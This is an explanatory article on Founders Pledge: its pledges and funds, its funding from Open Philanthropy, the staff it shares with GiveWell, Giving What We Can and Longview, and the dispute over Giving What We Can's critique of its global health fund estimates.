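# Founders Pledge and the effective altruism funders and evaluators around it

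## Founders Pledge, its counterparts and the staff they have shared

Founders Pledge is a nonprofit that asks entrepreneurs to commit part of their wealth to charity, advises them on where the money could do the most good, and makes grants from its own funds. According to Founders Pledge's *Our story*, it started in London in 2015 as an offshoot of Founders Forum, a network of European technology entrepreneurs. Open Charities' *Founders Pledge Ltd* lists two earlier names, Founders for Good and Founders Forum for Good, and a registration date of 15 June 2015. David Goldberg built the organization and led it until January 2026, when *Change and Continuity* (Goldberg, 2026) announced that Goldberg would become president and Charlotte Monico, the chief operating officer, would take over as chief executive.

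In October 2026 Founders Pledge had more than 2,300 members in over 50 countries, who had pledged $13.6 billion and given $2 billion, according to Founders Pledge's *Empowering entrepreneurs to do immense good*. Much of the gap between those sums is probably because many members promise a percentage of whatever they eventually make from their shares in a company. The minimum is 5 percent and the average is over 10, according to Founders Pledge's *FAQ*. The promise is legally binding, according to Giving What We Can's *Founders Pledge*, but members owe nothing if their shares never make them any money. Members can also choose a rising scale, such as 10 percent up to a threshold and 50 percent above it, and people who already have cash can pledge a fixed sum.

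Members choose who receives their money. Any nonprofit in the world qualifies, including a foundation they set up themselves, and so do some advocacy groups, but gifts to parties, candidates and political action committees don't count. Founders Pledge therefore influences where the money goes through advice and convenience.

The convenience comes mostly from a donor-advised fund, an account that a charity holds on a donor's behalf. The donor pays in cash or shares, typically gets tax relief at that point, and decides later which nonprofits should receive the money. Founders Pledge offers these accounts only to members and partners, and in Britain and the United States there are two kinds. A Premium account has a monthly fee, a choice of investments, and a discount on fees when the holder gives to something the research team recommends. A Core account has no monthly fee, but Founders Pledge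 puts the balance in money market funds and applies the gain or loss to its own running costs. The organization charges no membership fee and takes no cut of pledges, but it earns something from money that members have set aside and not yet granted.

The advice comes from a research team that identified 179 "high-impact funding opportunities" in the organization's first ten years, according to Founders Pledge's *Impact summary* (2025). Members make advised grants on the team's recommendation, typically through Founders Pledge's own accounts. Staff also make fund grants, deciding how to spend money that many donors have pooled. Hannah Yang, who handles communications for the research team, described ten of the largest grants of both kinds, including $8 million for a teaching program in African schools, $5 million for investigative reporters who track corruption, and $5 million for DEPLOY/US,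 which organizes American conservatives on climate change. DEPLOY/US received $23 million more in December 2025, the largest grant Founders Pledge has counted as high-impact.

Anyone can give to the funds. According to reference entries on the EA Forum, a discussion site, the Global Health and Development Fund (GHDF) and a climate fund opened in 2020, the Patient Philanthropy Fund in 2021, and the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund (GCR Fund) in 2022. The Patient Philanthropy Fund invests donations by default, perhaps for centuries, until its managers see an unusually good moment to spend. The GCR Fund makes grants on artificial intelligence, engineered pandemics, nuclear weapons and conflict between great powers. Founders Pledge's *Our Impact Model* reports a staff of more than 70 and a budget of $11.6 million in 2025.

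### The organizations around it

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out, using evidence and argument, how a given amount of money or effort can do the most good. They compare whole causes, such as malaria and pandemics, as well as charities within a cause. They also consider the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the donor had kept the money. Moore and Hoeijmakers (2025), both of Giving What We Can, count more than 60 effective giving organizations, which try to direct donations according to these ideas. Four of them matter most to Founders Pledge.

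Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest funder in the field. It is mainly a grantmaker, and its core funding comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It now lets other donors support its funds for particular causes, including one for the transition to advanced AI. It has also hired a managing director, Joe Huston, partly to expand its advisory practice for major philanthropists. Founders Pledge already offers similar advice, so the two may become competitors for some of the same donors.

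GiveWell evaluates health and poverty programs in poor countries, raises money for the ones that look most cost-effective, and makes grants to them. Elie Hassenfeld co-founded it in 2007 after failing to find data-driven recommendations for his own giving, and still runs it. More than 35,000 donors supported its work in 2025, according to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026). Coefficient Giving has historically been the largest single donor to the programs GiveWell recommends.

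Giving What We Can (GWWC) is also a pledge organization, but it recruits from the general public and its main pledge is 10 percent of income. *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation executive summary* puts its community at roughly 20,000 donors and pledgers. GWWC raises money but doesn't evaluate individual charities. Its researchers evaluate charity evaluators and base GWWC's recommendations on the ones whose work they trust.

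Longview Philanthropy is the organization most like Founders Pledge. Natalie Cargill founded it in 2018 to advise wealthy donors. Longview Philanthropy's *About* describes how its staff recommend grants, run funds and investigate opportunities in two programs, AI and nuclear weapons policy. The main difference is that Founders Pledge signs up entrepreneurs years before many of them have money to give and lets them give to anything, while Longview works with individual donors, without a pledge, on a short list of large risks.

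Moore and Hoeijmakers write that Founders Pledge is the only charity evaluator working on AI risks and pandemics, while Open Philanthropy, Longview and several others are grantmakers. They use "evaluator" to mean an organization that produces recommendations any donor can follow. In practice the two roles overlap, since Founders Pledge also makes grants and Longview also recommends grants.

The same two authors estimated how much money each organization moved in 2024. The last column below gives newer figures, which can't be compared with each other because each organization counts money by its own rules.

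| Organization | Whose money it directs | Moved in 2024, common rule | 2025, own count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | Chiefly Good Ventures' | about $650M | – |
| GiveWell | Individual donors' and Coefficient Giving's | about $240M | $427M |
| Founders Pledge | Its members', plus public gifts to its funds | $140M | $196M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors' | over $50M | – |
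| Giving What We Can | Pledgers' and other public donors' | $40M | over $80M |

Founders Pledge moved $222 million in 2024. Moore and Hoeijmakers counted money only if the donor paid it directly into the organization's accounts and it went on to a recipient that an impact-focused evaluator had recommended or funded. Because members can give to any nonprofit, $82 million, or 37 percent, didn't count. Some of that money may have done a great deal of good, but no such evaluator had recommended or funded its recipients. Founders Pledge is itself one of the accepted evaluators, and all its recommendations qualify, even though Giving What We Can decided in 2024 not to rely on the Founders Pledge Global Health and Development Fund (GHDF).

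The 2025 split looks similar. Members gave almost $298 million, about a third more than in 2024. Of that, $196 million, or 66 percent, went to what Founders Pledge's *Impact Summary* (2026) calls high-impact recommendations, up from 63 percent the year before. A Founders Pledge staff member who introduced Yang's post on the EA Forum said it was a common misconception that member interests primarily drive the organization. That seems fair for the research and the funds, but members direct about a third of the money according to their own interests.

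GiveWell puts its 2024 total at $397 million, far above the $240 million in the table. Part of the difference is probably that Moore and Hoeijmakers excluded Open Philanthropy's money to avoid counting it twice, but they don't explain the adjustment. Giving What We Can's $80 million is the amount its donors and pledgers record with it in a year, a looser measure than money passing through its accounts.

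Under the common rule, Founders Pledge accounted for roughly an eighth of the $1.2 billion that the field moved in 2024. Open Philanthropy and GiveWell together moved about three quarters, and Founders Pledge moved nearly half of the remaining $300 million or so. It had grown quickly. Moore and Hoeijmakers put its total at $25 million in 2022 and $80 million in 2023.

### Who has worked where

Two people who held senior research posts at Founders Pledge now work on malaria at GiveWell. Rosie Bettle led global health and development at Founders Pledge and ran its GHDF. She is now a senior program officer on the GiveWell team that funds mosquito control. Marinella Capriati was a research director at Founders Pledge and is now GiveWell's program director for malaria, according to the staff biographies in GiveWell's *Our People*. Malaria is GiveWell's largest area of grantmaking and received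 39 percent of the money it directed in 2025, more than three times the share of the next cause.

When Giving What We Can published its 2024 evaluation of the GHDF, which measured the fund against GiveWell, Bettle publicly defended the fund's approach and disclosed that she had managed it and now worked for GiveWell. Katrina Sill, who succeeded her and now runs the fund, came from outside this circle. She previously worked at Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organization that tests anti-poverty programs, and before that at the farming charity One Acre Fund, according to Founders Pledge's *Katrina Sill*.

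Caitlin Mc Gugan moved the other way, joining Founders Pledge as a senior researcher in May 2025 after six years in the same role at GiveWell. Her work there included leading cost-effectiveness research on GiveWell's top charities, according to Founders Pledge's *Caitlin Mc Gugan*. GiveWell's estimates, which she helped produce, are the usual benchmark for others in global health.

The most senior person to move between these organizations is Sjir Hoeijmakers, who went from Founders Pledge to Giving What We Can. He was a senior researcher at Founders Pledge, joined Giving What We Can as director of research in August 2022 and became its chief executive in November 2024. Between those two appointments, he set up its program for evaluating evaluators, according to Giving What We Can's *Sjir Hoeijmakers*. The program's later evaluation of the GHDF went against Founders Pledge, which is at least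 some evidence that loyalty to his former employer did not decide the result. While at Founders Pledge, he led the research and the effort to create the Patient Philanthropy Fund, according to Founders Pledge's *Sjir Hoeijmakers*, and he was a founding member of the fund's management committee. He also co-wrote the money-moved estimates above.

Christian Ruhl's move from Founders Pledge to Open Philanthropy is the one that matters for AI and other catastrophic risks. Ruhl joined Founders Pledge in November 2021 (Founders Pledge, *Christian Ruhl*) from Perry World House, a global affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania, and rose from researcher to head of catastrophic risks and manager of the GCR Fund. In June 2025 Ruhl left for Open Philanthropy, starting as a senior program associate in biosecurity (Open Philanthropy, *Christian Ruhl*). Ruhl is now associate program officer for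 biosecurity and pandemic preparedness (Coefficient Giving, *Christian Ruhl*).

Founders Pledge works most closely with Coefficient Giving on biosecurity. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* says that staff cooperate with partners in that field, "particularly Coefficient Giving", to fill gaps and bring in new donors. Ruhl, who used to run the GCR Fund, now works for its closest partner. That very likely makes conversations easier, but neither organization has described Ruhl's part in them, and the cooperation may well be older than the move.

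Seven months later, in January 2026, Founders Pledge announced Libbie Prescott as the program's next head. Prescott has a doctorate in molecular biology from Oxford and had been a US diplomat, a faculty member at Georgetown University and a program director at the US National Academies, according to Founders Pledge's *Welcoming Dr. Libbie Prescott* (2026). Her current position is unclear. By September 2026 the program's staff list gave Matt Lerner as program lead and did not include her. Her biography, Founders Pledge's *Libbie Prescott*, was still online in November and gave her title as lead, but Founders Pledge keeps pages for people who have left, including Hoeijmakers, so the biography is weak evidence that she still holds the post.

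Lerner has headed the whole research team since July 2021 and earlier worked as a data scientist and journalist at the World Bank and *The Economist*. Sammy Martin, the program's senior researcher, joined in 2025 from the Transformative Futures Institute, where he worked on forecasting catastrophic risks from AI. Before that he studied AI conflict scenarios with the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the worst outcomes of advanced AI. He also wrote Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). The program also has a research assistant. None of the three biographies includes a job at Coefficient Giving, Longview, Giving What We Can or GiveWell.

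Founders Pledge's team is also very small, with three people covering AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons and great-power conflict. Longview lists ten on its AI program alone. With so few staff, Founders Pledge can hardly investigate the whole field from scratch, and probably has to choose a few niches or rely on what other funders have already learned.

Stephen Clare, a former applied researcher at Founders Pledge, has gained some prominence in AI governance. After leaving Founders Pledge, he was a research fellow at the Forethought Foundation, where he worked on the philosopher Will MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (Clare, *Stephen Clare*). He then worked at a Canadian policy institute, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, before joining GovAI, an AI governance research center, where he oversees research processes and programs (GovAI, *Stephen Clare*). He was also one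 of two lead writers of the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review of the evidence with an advisory panel from 30 countries. These biographies don't connect his later posts with Founders Pledge's grants.

Four people are documented as having moved from Founders Pledge to one of the other four organizations, and one as having moved the other way. This count depends on what each organization publishes. GiveWell lists previous employers for nearly all its staff, but Longview lists almost none, so a move between Founders Pledge and Longview could easily go unrecorded.

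The documented tie to Longview is Luke Ding, an investor and philanthropist who sits on its advisory board. He has also been a trustee of Founders Pledge's British charity since 23 June 2022, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees Founders Pledge Ltd*. His Founders Pledge role carries more formal authority, because trustees are legally responsible for controlling a charity's work. Ding and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder and a prominent funder of AI safety work, are among several dozen donors whom Founders Pledge thanks for helping to pay its running costs. Founders Pledge also lists Tallinn as an adviser.

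GiveWell and Coefficient Giving have far more people in common. Cari Tuna, who chairs Coefficient Giving, sits on GiveWell's board, as does Norma Altshuler, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on global aid policy. GiveWell's chief operating officer and chief of staff both used to work at Open Philanthropy. Founders Pledge's link to Coefficient Giving is mainly financial. Coefficient Giving is listed among Founders Pledge's supporting foundations and has paid part of its operating costs for years.

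## Operating grants from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy made seven awards to Founders Pledge between 2016 and 2025, totaling $15,255,600. All but $250,000 was general support, which Founders Pledge can spend on whatever it needs. The yearly amounts have risen since 2021, but Founders Pledge has grown so much that they cover a far smaller share of its costs than they did at the start.

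| Awarded | Amount | Term | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,032,947 | Two years | Expansion to Germany, France and Sweden; hiring a developer |
| February 2018 | $5,222,653, in three grants | Three years | Renewal; less staff time spent on fundraising |
| December 2020 | $1,500,000 | Not stated | Growing the effective altruism community |
| November 2021 | $1,000,000 | Not stated | General support |
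| February 2023 | $2,250,000 | Two years | Growing the effective altruism community |
| Probably November 2023 | $250,000 | Not stated | A match campaign to increase members' gifts to highly effective charities |
| March 2025 | $4,000,000 | 2025 and 2026 | Helping people do good with their careers and donations |

The match's date of November 2023 is inferred from Good Ventures' *Founders Pledge — General Support (2025)*, which says the latest award followed support in that month. No other known award fits that date.

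The 2016 grant was meant to help Founders Pledge set up in three more European countries, but the expansion mostly didn't happen. Founders Pledge was then a new organization that asked founders for at least 2 percent of their proceeds. Open Philanthropy gave the money through the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that builds the effective altruism movement. By September 2017, Founders Pledge had only 75 pledges in Germany, worth about $13 million or 4 percent of its total, and had decided not to open offices in Paris or Stockholm for the time being, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with David Goldberg* (2017).

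Open Philanthropy renewed its support with five times as much money, although it acknowledged in *Founders Pledge — General Support (2018)* that the European expansion had fallen short and that Founders Pledge had turned to the United States and Canada. The funder counted in Founders Pledge's favor that pledges had grown and that a large share of members' donations had gone to organizations that take an evidence-based approach. It also hoped that staff would spend less time raising money for their own salaries and more time securing pledges.

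The renewal was largely a bet on future giving. Members had pledged about $338 million by then, but there had been only 29 exits (full or partial sales of a founder's shares), which were expected to bring $18 million to charity. Goldberg told Open Philanthropy that startups take an average of about seven years to go from a series A, an early investment round, to an exit. He expected a 2018 budget of £1.2 million to £1.6 million, or very roughly $2 million. Spread evenly over three years, the renewal came to $1.7 million a year, so Open Philanthropy may have been covering nearly all of Founders Pledge's planned costs.

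### Why a grantmaker pays another organization's running costs

A dollar spent on a fundraiser's salary might bring in several dollars for malaria nets, and so do more good than a dollar given directly for nets. But some of the donors would have given anyway, and some choose charities that do less good per dollar than the grantmaker's own grants.

*Updates on Open Philanthropy's Effective Giving & Careers Program* (Basnak and Snowden 2025) explains how the funder adjusts for both problems. Staff score the recipients of the money relative to a GiveWell top charity, which counts as 100 percent. They also give a fundraiser less credit the more likely its donors were to give anyway. The program's grantees raised about $430 million in 2023 and 2024, or about $160 million after these adjustments. The average return was about six adjusted dollars for each dollar of support.

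Open Philanthropy had a budget of about $7 million for effective giving organizations in 2025, according to Moore and Hoeijmakers. It strongly preferred to fund no more than half of an organization's budget, and it looked for an adjusted return above 2x, often closer to 5x. Basnak and Snowden justify the 50 percent limit on the grounds that these groups can usually raise money elsewhere, for example from individual donors or from tips added to donations.

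Open Philanthropy wants a return well above 1x, even though any return above 1x is in principle a gain. It explained in June 2025 that if a grant is expected to raise only slightly more than it costs, a small error in the calculation could mean that the grant does harm. It also worried about a "meta-trap", in which a movement keeps spending on its own growth and too little reaches the people it set out to help.

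Founders Pledge (2025) reported that for every dollar it received for operations in 2024, its community gave $26 to charity, including $16 to opportunities its researchers had vetted. That $16 is before any adjustment. Suppose that half of it is counterfactual, and that the recipients do half as much good per dollar as Open Philanthropy's own grants. Then the adjusted return is

16 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 4

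or 4x. Both halves are assumptions chosen for illustration. On these numbers Founders Pledge clears the 2x minimum but misses 5x. If only a quarter of the giving is counterfactual, the return drops to 2x. Open Philanthropy's adjustments left 37 percent of the money its grantees raised, and at that rate Founders Pledge would come out at about 6x.

The $16 figure for 2024 is also a high starting point, because it compares one year's costs with gifts that earlier years' work helped to secure. From 2015 to 2024, Founders Pledge moved $7 to its recommendations per operating dollar, which becomes 1.75x on the same assumptions. That is probably too low, because most members who signed up in the later years have not sold their companies yet.

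A few very rich donors also account for much of the 2024 result. Founders Pledge's *Trustees' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2024) describes its Philanthropy Partnerships program, in which staff develop research questions with ultra-wealthy donors. These donors gave over $85 million of the $143 million that went to vetted opportunities that year. Without their donations, but with the program's costs still counted, the ratio would have been between $6 and $7. The counterfactual share therefore depends heavily on what a small number of people would otherwise have done with their money, which is very hard to estimate from outside.

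The 2024 ratio is also an average, while a grantmaker deciding on a renewal needs to know how much its own money would add. In the comments on Coefficient Giving's 2026 call for proposals, one reader argued that if effective giving groups really returned 6x, they must be drastically underfunded. A Coefficient Giving employee from another team replied that 6x was probably an average, and that the next dollar could bring in much less. Likewise, the average can't show how much giving would disappear if Founders Pledge lost $2 million a year, because that depends on what it would cut and whether other donors would make up the loss.

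### How much of the budget the grants cover

Dividing the $140 million that Founders Pledge moved in 2024 by 16 implies costs of about $8.8 million. The audited accounts show a similar amount, with £7.3 million spent on operations that year, or about $9.3 million at the exchange rate the trustees used. The current grant averages $2 million a year, which would have been 21 percent of that $9.3 million. It is about 17 percent of the $11.6 million budget for 2025, the first year the grant covers. Open Philanthropy's previous grant, which covered 2024, averaged $1.1 million a year, or 12 percent of that year's operating spending.

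Founders Pledge is therefore well under the 50 percent limit. Members gave over 53 percent of its operating money in 2024. The Foundry is a group of donors who make multi-year commitments of over $100,000 if they are members, or over $250,000 if they are not. An annual program accepts gifts of $5,000 or more. Bank interest brought in another £957,000, or about $1.2 million, slightly more than Open Philanthropy's average for the year.

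One outside donor made an eight-figure gift and put 4.8 percent of it toward operating expenses. This is probably the $40 million climate donation that the trustees mention elsewhere in the report. If so, about $2 million went to operating expenses, as much as Coefficient Giving now gives for them in a year, though the donor may have given only once.

The trustees still list dependence on donors as a significant risk, because non-members supply 47 percent of operating income and could withdraw suddenly. At the end of 2024 the group held $18 million in unrestricted cash, enough for 19 months of spending. The trustees raised their minimum to 15 months for 2025, which left about $3.8 million above the minimum, enough to replace the Coefficient Giving grant for nearly two years.

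It isn't known whether support will continue after 2026. A spring 2026 copy of the funder's grants database, in Longterm Wiki's *Founders Pledge — General Support (2025)*, lists no award after the current one. That is little evidence either way, because Open Philanthropy made the current award in March 2025, after the period it covers had begun, and a renewal on the same schedule would come in early 2027.

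A renewal seems likely, though perhaps for a different amount. According to Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026), the program has nearly three times its usual funding this year and wants to give its best performers multi-year support. Its grantees raised about $250 million in 2024, and Founders Pledge's $140 million was more than half of that if the funder counts roughly as Moore and Hoeijmakers do. Dropping Founders Pledge would therefore make the program look much smaller.

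### The same funder behind the other organizations

Coefficient Giving also helps pay the running costs of Longview, GiveWell and Giving What We Can. Of the three, Longview has received the most in operating grants whose amounts are public. Good Ventures' *Longview Philanthropy — General Support (October 2024)* records an award of $15,961,273 for operational costs, which is more than all of Founders Pledge's awards since 2016 combined. Longview also received about $4 million in an earlier general support grant listed by Open Philanthropy. Longview moved less than half as much money as Founders Pledge in 2024. The 2024 grant has no stated term, so its yearly value is unclear, but Longview very likely depends on this funder more than Founders Pledge does.

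Under a formal limit, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures can cover at most 20 percent of GiveWell's operating expenses, close to the share they cover at Founders Pledge. The limit doesn't apply to grants that pass through GiveWell to health programs. Coefficient Giving has raised its near-term commitment for those grants to $1 billion, according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

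Giving What We Can received $785,000 in February 2024, according to Good Ventures' *Giving What We Can — General Support (February 2024)*, and another $2.2 million from Open Philanthropy that November. Both grants came from the program that now supports Founders Pledge, so Giving What We Can competes for the same budget as an organization whose research it evaluates.

All four organizations could lose funding at once if Coefficient Giving changed its priorities or the fortune behind Good Ventures shrank. Basnak and Snowden write that their program is the largest funder of most of its grantees, and that most would probably have to shrink or close without it. Moore and Hoeijmakers find that the field relies less on Open Philanthropy and GiveWell every year, but their finding is about money moved to charities. That money can come from more sources while one funder still pays the organizations'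 salaries. Founders Pledge is better protected than most because so many of its members pay for its work.

The money could also affect what Founders Pledge recommends. General support leaves it free to choose its research, but Coefficient Giving's calculation counts donations for more when they go to charities it rates highly. Founders Pledge therefore has some financial reason to agree with Coefficient Giving. The incentive is probably weak, since the money is about a sixth of the budget, and none of the grant descriptions includes a request for particular recommendations. The incentive also applies more to global health than to AI, because the current grant comes from a program that works mainly on human and animal welfare and uses GiveWell's top charities as its standard. Longview's support, by contrast, comes from a program on global catastrophic risks.

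Founders Pledge's 2024 accounts include a £5 million grant (about $6.4 million) to Open Philanthropy, and its 2023 figures include £2.4 million for GiveWell. The accounts combine members' own gifts with grants from the Founders Pledge funds, so either payment could have been one member's choice.

### Founders Pledge's own grants to effective giving groups

Founders Pledge also funds other effective giving organizations, typically with $50,000 to $300,000 each. According to Moore and Hoeijmakers, it looks for an adjusted return of 2x to 3x, so it can support groups that meet Open Philanthropy's minimum but fall short of the 5x that Open Philanthropy often wants. One recipient is Giving Multiplier, a website developed with the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene that encourages people to split a donation between a charity they love and a highly effective one, according to Founders Pledge's *High-Impact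 Grantees Funded by Our Community*.

Founders Pledge's method is close to Open Philanthropy's. In its guide to giving multipliers, Founders Pledge starts with a gross multiplier and adjusts it with a quality factor and a labor factor to get a net multiplier. The labor factor presumably reflects the good that an organization's staff could have done in other jobs, which Basnak and Snowden don't include in their two adjustments. The guide also models the whole effective giving community as a single agent, so a fundraiser gains nothing by winning over a donor who was already giving to an equally good charity.

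## How Founders Pledge's research is judged against GiveWell's

In global health, Founders Pledge borrows from GiveWell and also tries to find opportunities that GiveWell has missed. Founders Pledge's short profile *GiveWell* lists the organization as a research partner. Both compare the good a grant does per dollar with that of cash transfers. Founders Pledge's health fund, the GHDF, made a grant only if a back-of-the-envelope calculation (BOTEC) estimated that it would do more than ten times as much good per dollar as giving cash to poor households through the charity GiveDirectly. GiveWell's bar in November 2024 was also ten times cash.

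The GHDF gave some of its money on GiveWell's advice, to top charities such as New Incentives and the Against Malaria Foundation. One EA Forum user calculated that 72 percent of the $1.7 million the fund granted between November 2020 and September 2023 went to organizations that other effective altruism funders already supported. Rosie Bettle, who ran the fund at the time, agreed that most of the money had gone to such groups. But the calculation also counted charities that Founders Pledge had funded before GiveWell did, so the share that followed other funders was lower than 72 percent.

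The GHDF's most distinctive feature was its small grants, often between $50,000 and $200,000, to charities that had outgrown their first seed money but weren't ready for grants in the millions. The fund was also small, granting $985,000 in 2023, according to Founders Pledge's *Global health & development*, while the organization's whole community gave $92.9 million to global health that year.

### Charities that Founders Pledge funded first

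Family Empowerment Media broadcasts radio programs about contraception in Nigeria. In May 2022 GiveWell published a note saying such campaigns did not look highly cost-effective. That August the GHDF gave the charity $70,000, partly to help it win funding for a randomized trial, according to Founders Pledge's *Family Empowerment Media (FEM)*. The same month, the charity's co-founder told GiveWell that its model was too pessimistic, because the charity reached people cheaply in places where many women die in pregnancy and childbirth. GiveWell looked at the question again and in March 2023 recommended $500,000 for radio transmitters for the trial.

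Founders Pledge was about seven months ahead of GiveWell, but GiveWell was paying for a trial to find out whether the program worked. GiveWell's *Family Empowerment Media — Radio Transmitters for an RCT (March 2023)* describes the investigation as shallow and the cost-effectiveness estimate as highly uncertain. GiveWell also estimated a 40 percent chance that the charity would have raised the full cost of the trial by July without GiveWell's help.

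Taimaka, which treats malnourished children in Nigeria's Gombe state, is a better example. In 2023, Founders Pledge members and the GHDF gave it $283,000 to fill an urgent funding gap, enough to treat 2,000 more children the next year. In November 2024, GiveWell recommended about $4.8 million for three years of treatment. GiveWell's *Taimaka* (2025) estimates the program at roughly 9x cash, slightly below the bar, with a 30 percent chance that better data would lift it above. GiveWell made the grant anyway because Taimaka might later be able to use far more money well. Including that possibility raised the estimate to 13x, though GiveWell warned against taking that figure literally.

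GiveWell also followed Founders Pledge in funding kangaroo care, in which mothers keep underweight newborns against their skin. The GHDF supported the research institute r.i.c.e. during a severe funding shortage before GiveWell awarded it $2.4 million, according to GiveWell's *r.i.c.e. — Newborn Care Program Focused on Kangaroo Mother Care (November 2022)*. Two years later, GiveWell gave almost $2 million to Ansh, another GHDF grantee, according to GiveWell's *Ansh — Kangaroo Care Scaling Grant, Rajasthan, India (December 2024)*.

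Founders Pledge seems reasonably good at spotting young charities, but it often chose from a pool that someone else had already screened. Family Empowerment Media and the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, which campaigns against lead paint, both came out of Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator that researches charity ideas and recruits people to carry them out. Founders Pledge gave the lead project $160,000 in 2022, before Open Philanthropy's grants. Founders Pledge's *From Rapid Response to Lasting Impact* (2025) says this early money "likely played a role" in attracting other funders. The incubator had produced the first cost-effectiveness estimates for its charities, so Founders Pledge deserves credit for backing them early but not for discovering them.

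### Giving What We Can's evaluation

Giving What We Can also uses its evaluations to decide who advises its funds. When choosing which evaluators to examine, it favors those its donors already support and that it can realistically assess in the time available. Staff request documents, then identify the questions whose answers would settle the decision. They show these questions to the evaluator and to outside experts, and investigate until they can justify a conclusion.

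Giving What We Can's *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators* (2024) reports that evaluating each organization that year took about ten researcher-days, including planning and correspondence. For Founders Pledge's Global Health and Development Fund, the staff checked three grant evaluations in detail. They picked relatively large grants because they expected Founders Pledge to have done its most careful work on those, and they found a significant problem in each evaluation.

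- The first BOTEC gave 42x GiveDirectly. When Founders Pledge reused it for a later grant, an extra zero came to light in one of the inputs, and the corrected figure was 12x.
- The second concerned a treatment that helps children above a certain age, but the BOTEC applied the benefit to all childhood deaths. Most of those happen in the first few months of life. Giving What We Can thought this overstated the impact by about 50 percent, and its corrections brought the grant below 10x.
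- The third assumed a 35 percent chance that a new technology would spread widely, with little justification. About six months later Founders Pledge used 25 percent in a new evaluation and did not explain the change. With 25 percent in the original calculation, that grant also fell below 10x.

Three grants are a small sample. If one in five of the fund's BOTECs fell below 10x after correction, a random draw of three would still include at least two of those about 10 percent of the time. But the draw wasn't random, and choosing the larger grants should have favored the fund.

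Giving What We Can was also worried because Bettle had just left. It doubted that the fund had enough internal review, such as red-teaming (having a colleague look for flaws), to keep its quality steady under a new manager. Bettle had earlier written that even quick grants were red-teamed, but if so, the reviewers missed some fairly basic mistakes.

Giving What We Can therefore declined to recommend the GHDF. It thought the fund might already match GiveWell, but that the evidence did not justify telling donors that it did. It credited Founders Pledge with funding several charities before GiveWell did, and kept the fund on its donation platform.

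### The dispute over small grants

Matt Lerner, Founders Pledge's research director, replied to Giving What We Can's evaluation in the same EA Forum discussion where the animal charity evaluator ACE responded to its own (ACE, 2024). Lerner called the evaluation thorough and said it would help Founders Pledge improve its processes, but doubted that anyone except GiveWell could pass. Lerner thought Giving What We Can was using GiveWell as the standard for research habits and certainty as well as for results.

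Lerner mainly argued that the GHDF could use its time better by looking for other promising charities than by making the estimate for a $100,000 grant more precise. Some of the charities it never reaches might close or stay small. The fund is risk-neutral, so it cares about the average result of its grants and accepts that some will fail. Lerner acknowledged that spending less time on each estimate causes more mistakes and that Founders Pledge should make fewer of them. But he thought donors should also look at the fund's record, including the grantees that GiveWell or others later chose to support.

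Bettle, by then at GiveWell and speaking personally, took responsibility for most of the errors. She knew of no grant that had clearly failed, although many were too recent to judge, and asked why three rough calculations should count for more than what happened after the grants. She also pointed out that an early BOTEC usually leaves out the value of helping a charity grow until it can absorb much more money. The Taimaka grant supports her point, since most of the increase in GiveWell's estimate from 9x to 13x came from that kind of value.

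Giving What We Can replied that it did not object to rough BOTECs if they used cautious assumptions and still cleared the bar. It was willing to overlook an isolated mistake, so it had checked three grants, and it found too many mistakes. It also thought the BOTECs deserved scrutiny because the fund required every grant to score above 10x, and it knew of no grant that had met that requirement and then been ineligible.

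It replied that the fund's past successes came in clusters, such as charities from the same incubator. The number of such charities is limited, so an extra donation to the GHDF would probably pay for something else. It was also unclear whether the next manager would make equally good choices.

Lerner is surely right that a $70,000 grant doesn't merit a GiveWell-sized investigation. GiveWell spent little time on its own $500,000 grant to Family Empowerment Media. But an extra zero is a different kind of problem from an uncertain estimate, and a second person could have checked for it without taking much time away from new grants. The record of later support is also evidence, but it's weaker than it first appears. A later funder may be paying to learn more or betting on growth, so its grant doesn't confirm the original estimate.

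The two sides were also partly answering different questions. Bettle said she had focused on donors who would not otherwise have given to GiveWell, so whether the GHDF beat GiveWell mattered less to her decisions. If a founder would otherwise have given to a university, a fund slightly worse than GiveWell could still be a large improvement. Giving What We Can was advising people who could choose either one, so the comparison with GiveWell was the one that mattered for them.

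So far Lerner's prediction has held in global health. In 2025 Giving What We Can doubled its effort to about 20 researcher-days per organization, kept GiveWell and turned down the Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effect on wellbeing. *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) names GiveWell as the only evaluator Giving What We Can relies on in global health. GiveWell faced an easier test that year, because it had passed in 2023 and only had to show that it had kept up its standards. But an organization that fails can pass later, as ACE's Movement Grants program did in 2024 after falling short in 2023 and making changes.

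### Why errors inflate the grants that get funded

Bettle expected some of her back-of-the-envelope estimates to be too high and others too low. But these errors won't cancel out among the grants a fund actually makes, because a grant is more likely to be chosen if its estimate is too high.

Suppose a funder can support 16 of 100 projects, and all 100 are really worth about 10 units. Its estimates are correct on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 3, so roughly two thirds of them land within 3 units of the truth. The funder picks the 16 highest. The top 16 percent of a bell curve averages about 1.52 standard deviations above the middle, so the chosen projects appear to be worth

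10 + 1.52 × 3 ≈ 14.6

units each, when they are really worth 10. No harm comes of it here, since any other 16 would have done equally well. When projects differ, the same errors can push a worse one ahead of a better one, or lift it over a bar it should have missed.

Lerner agreed that uncertainty inflates the estimates for funded grants, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. But he noted that it matters less when the true values vary a lot. If true values and errors both follow bell curves and are unrelated, the share of a project's estimated advantage over the average project that is real is, on average,

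true variance / (true variance + error variance)

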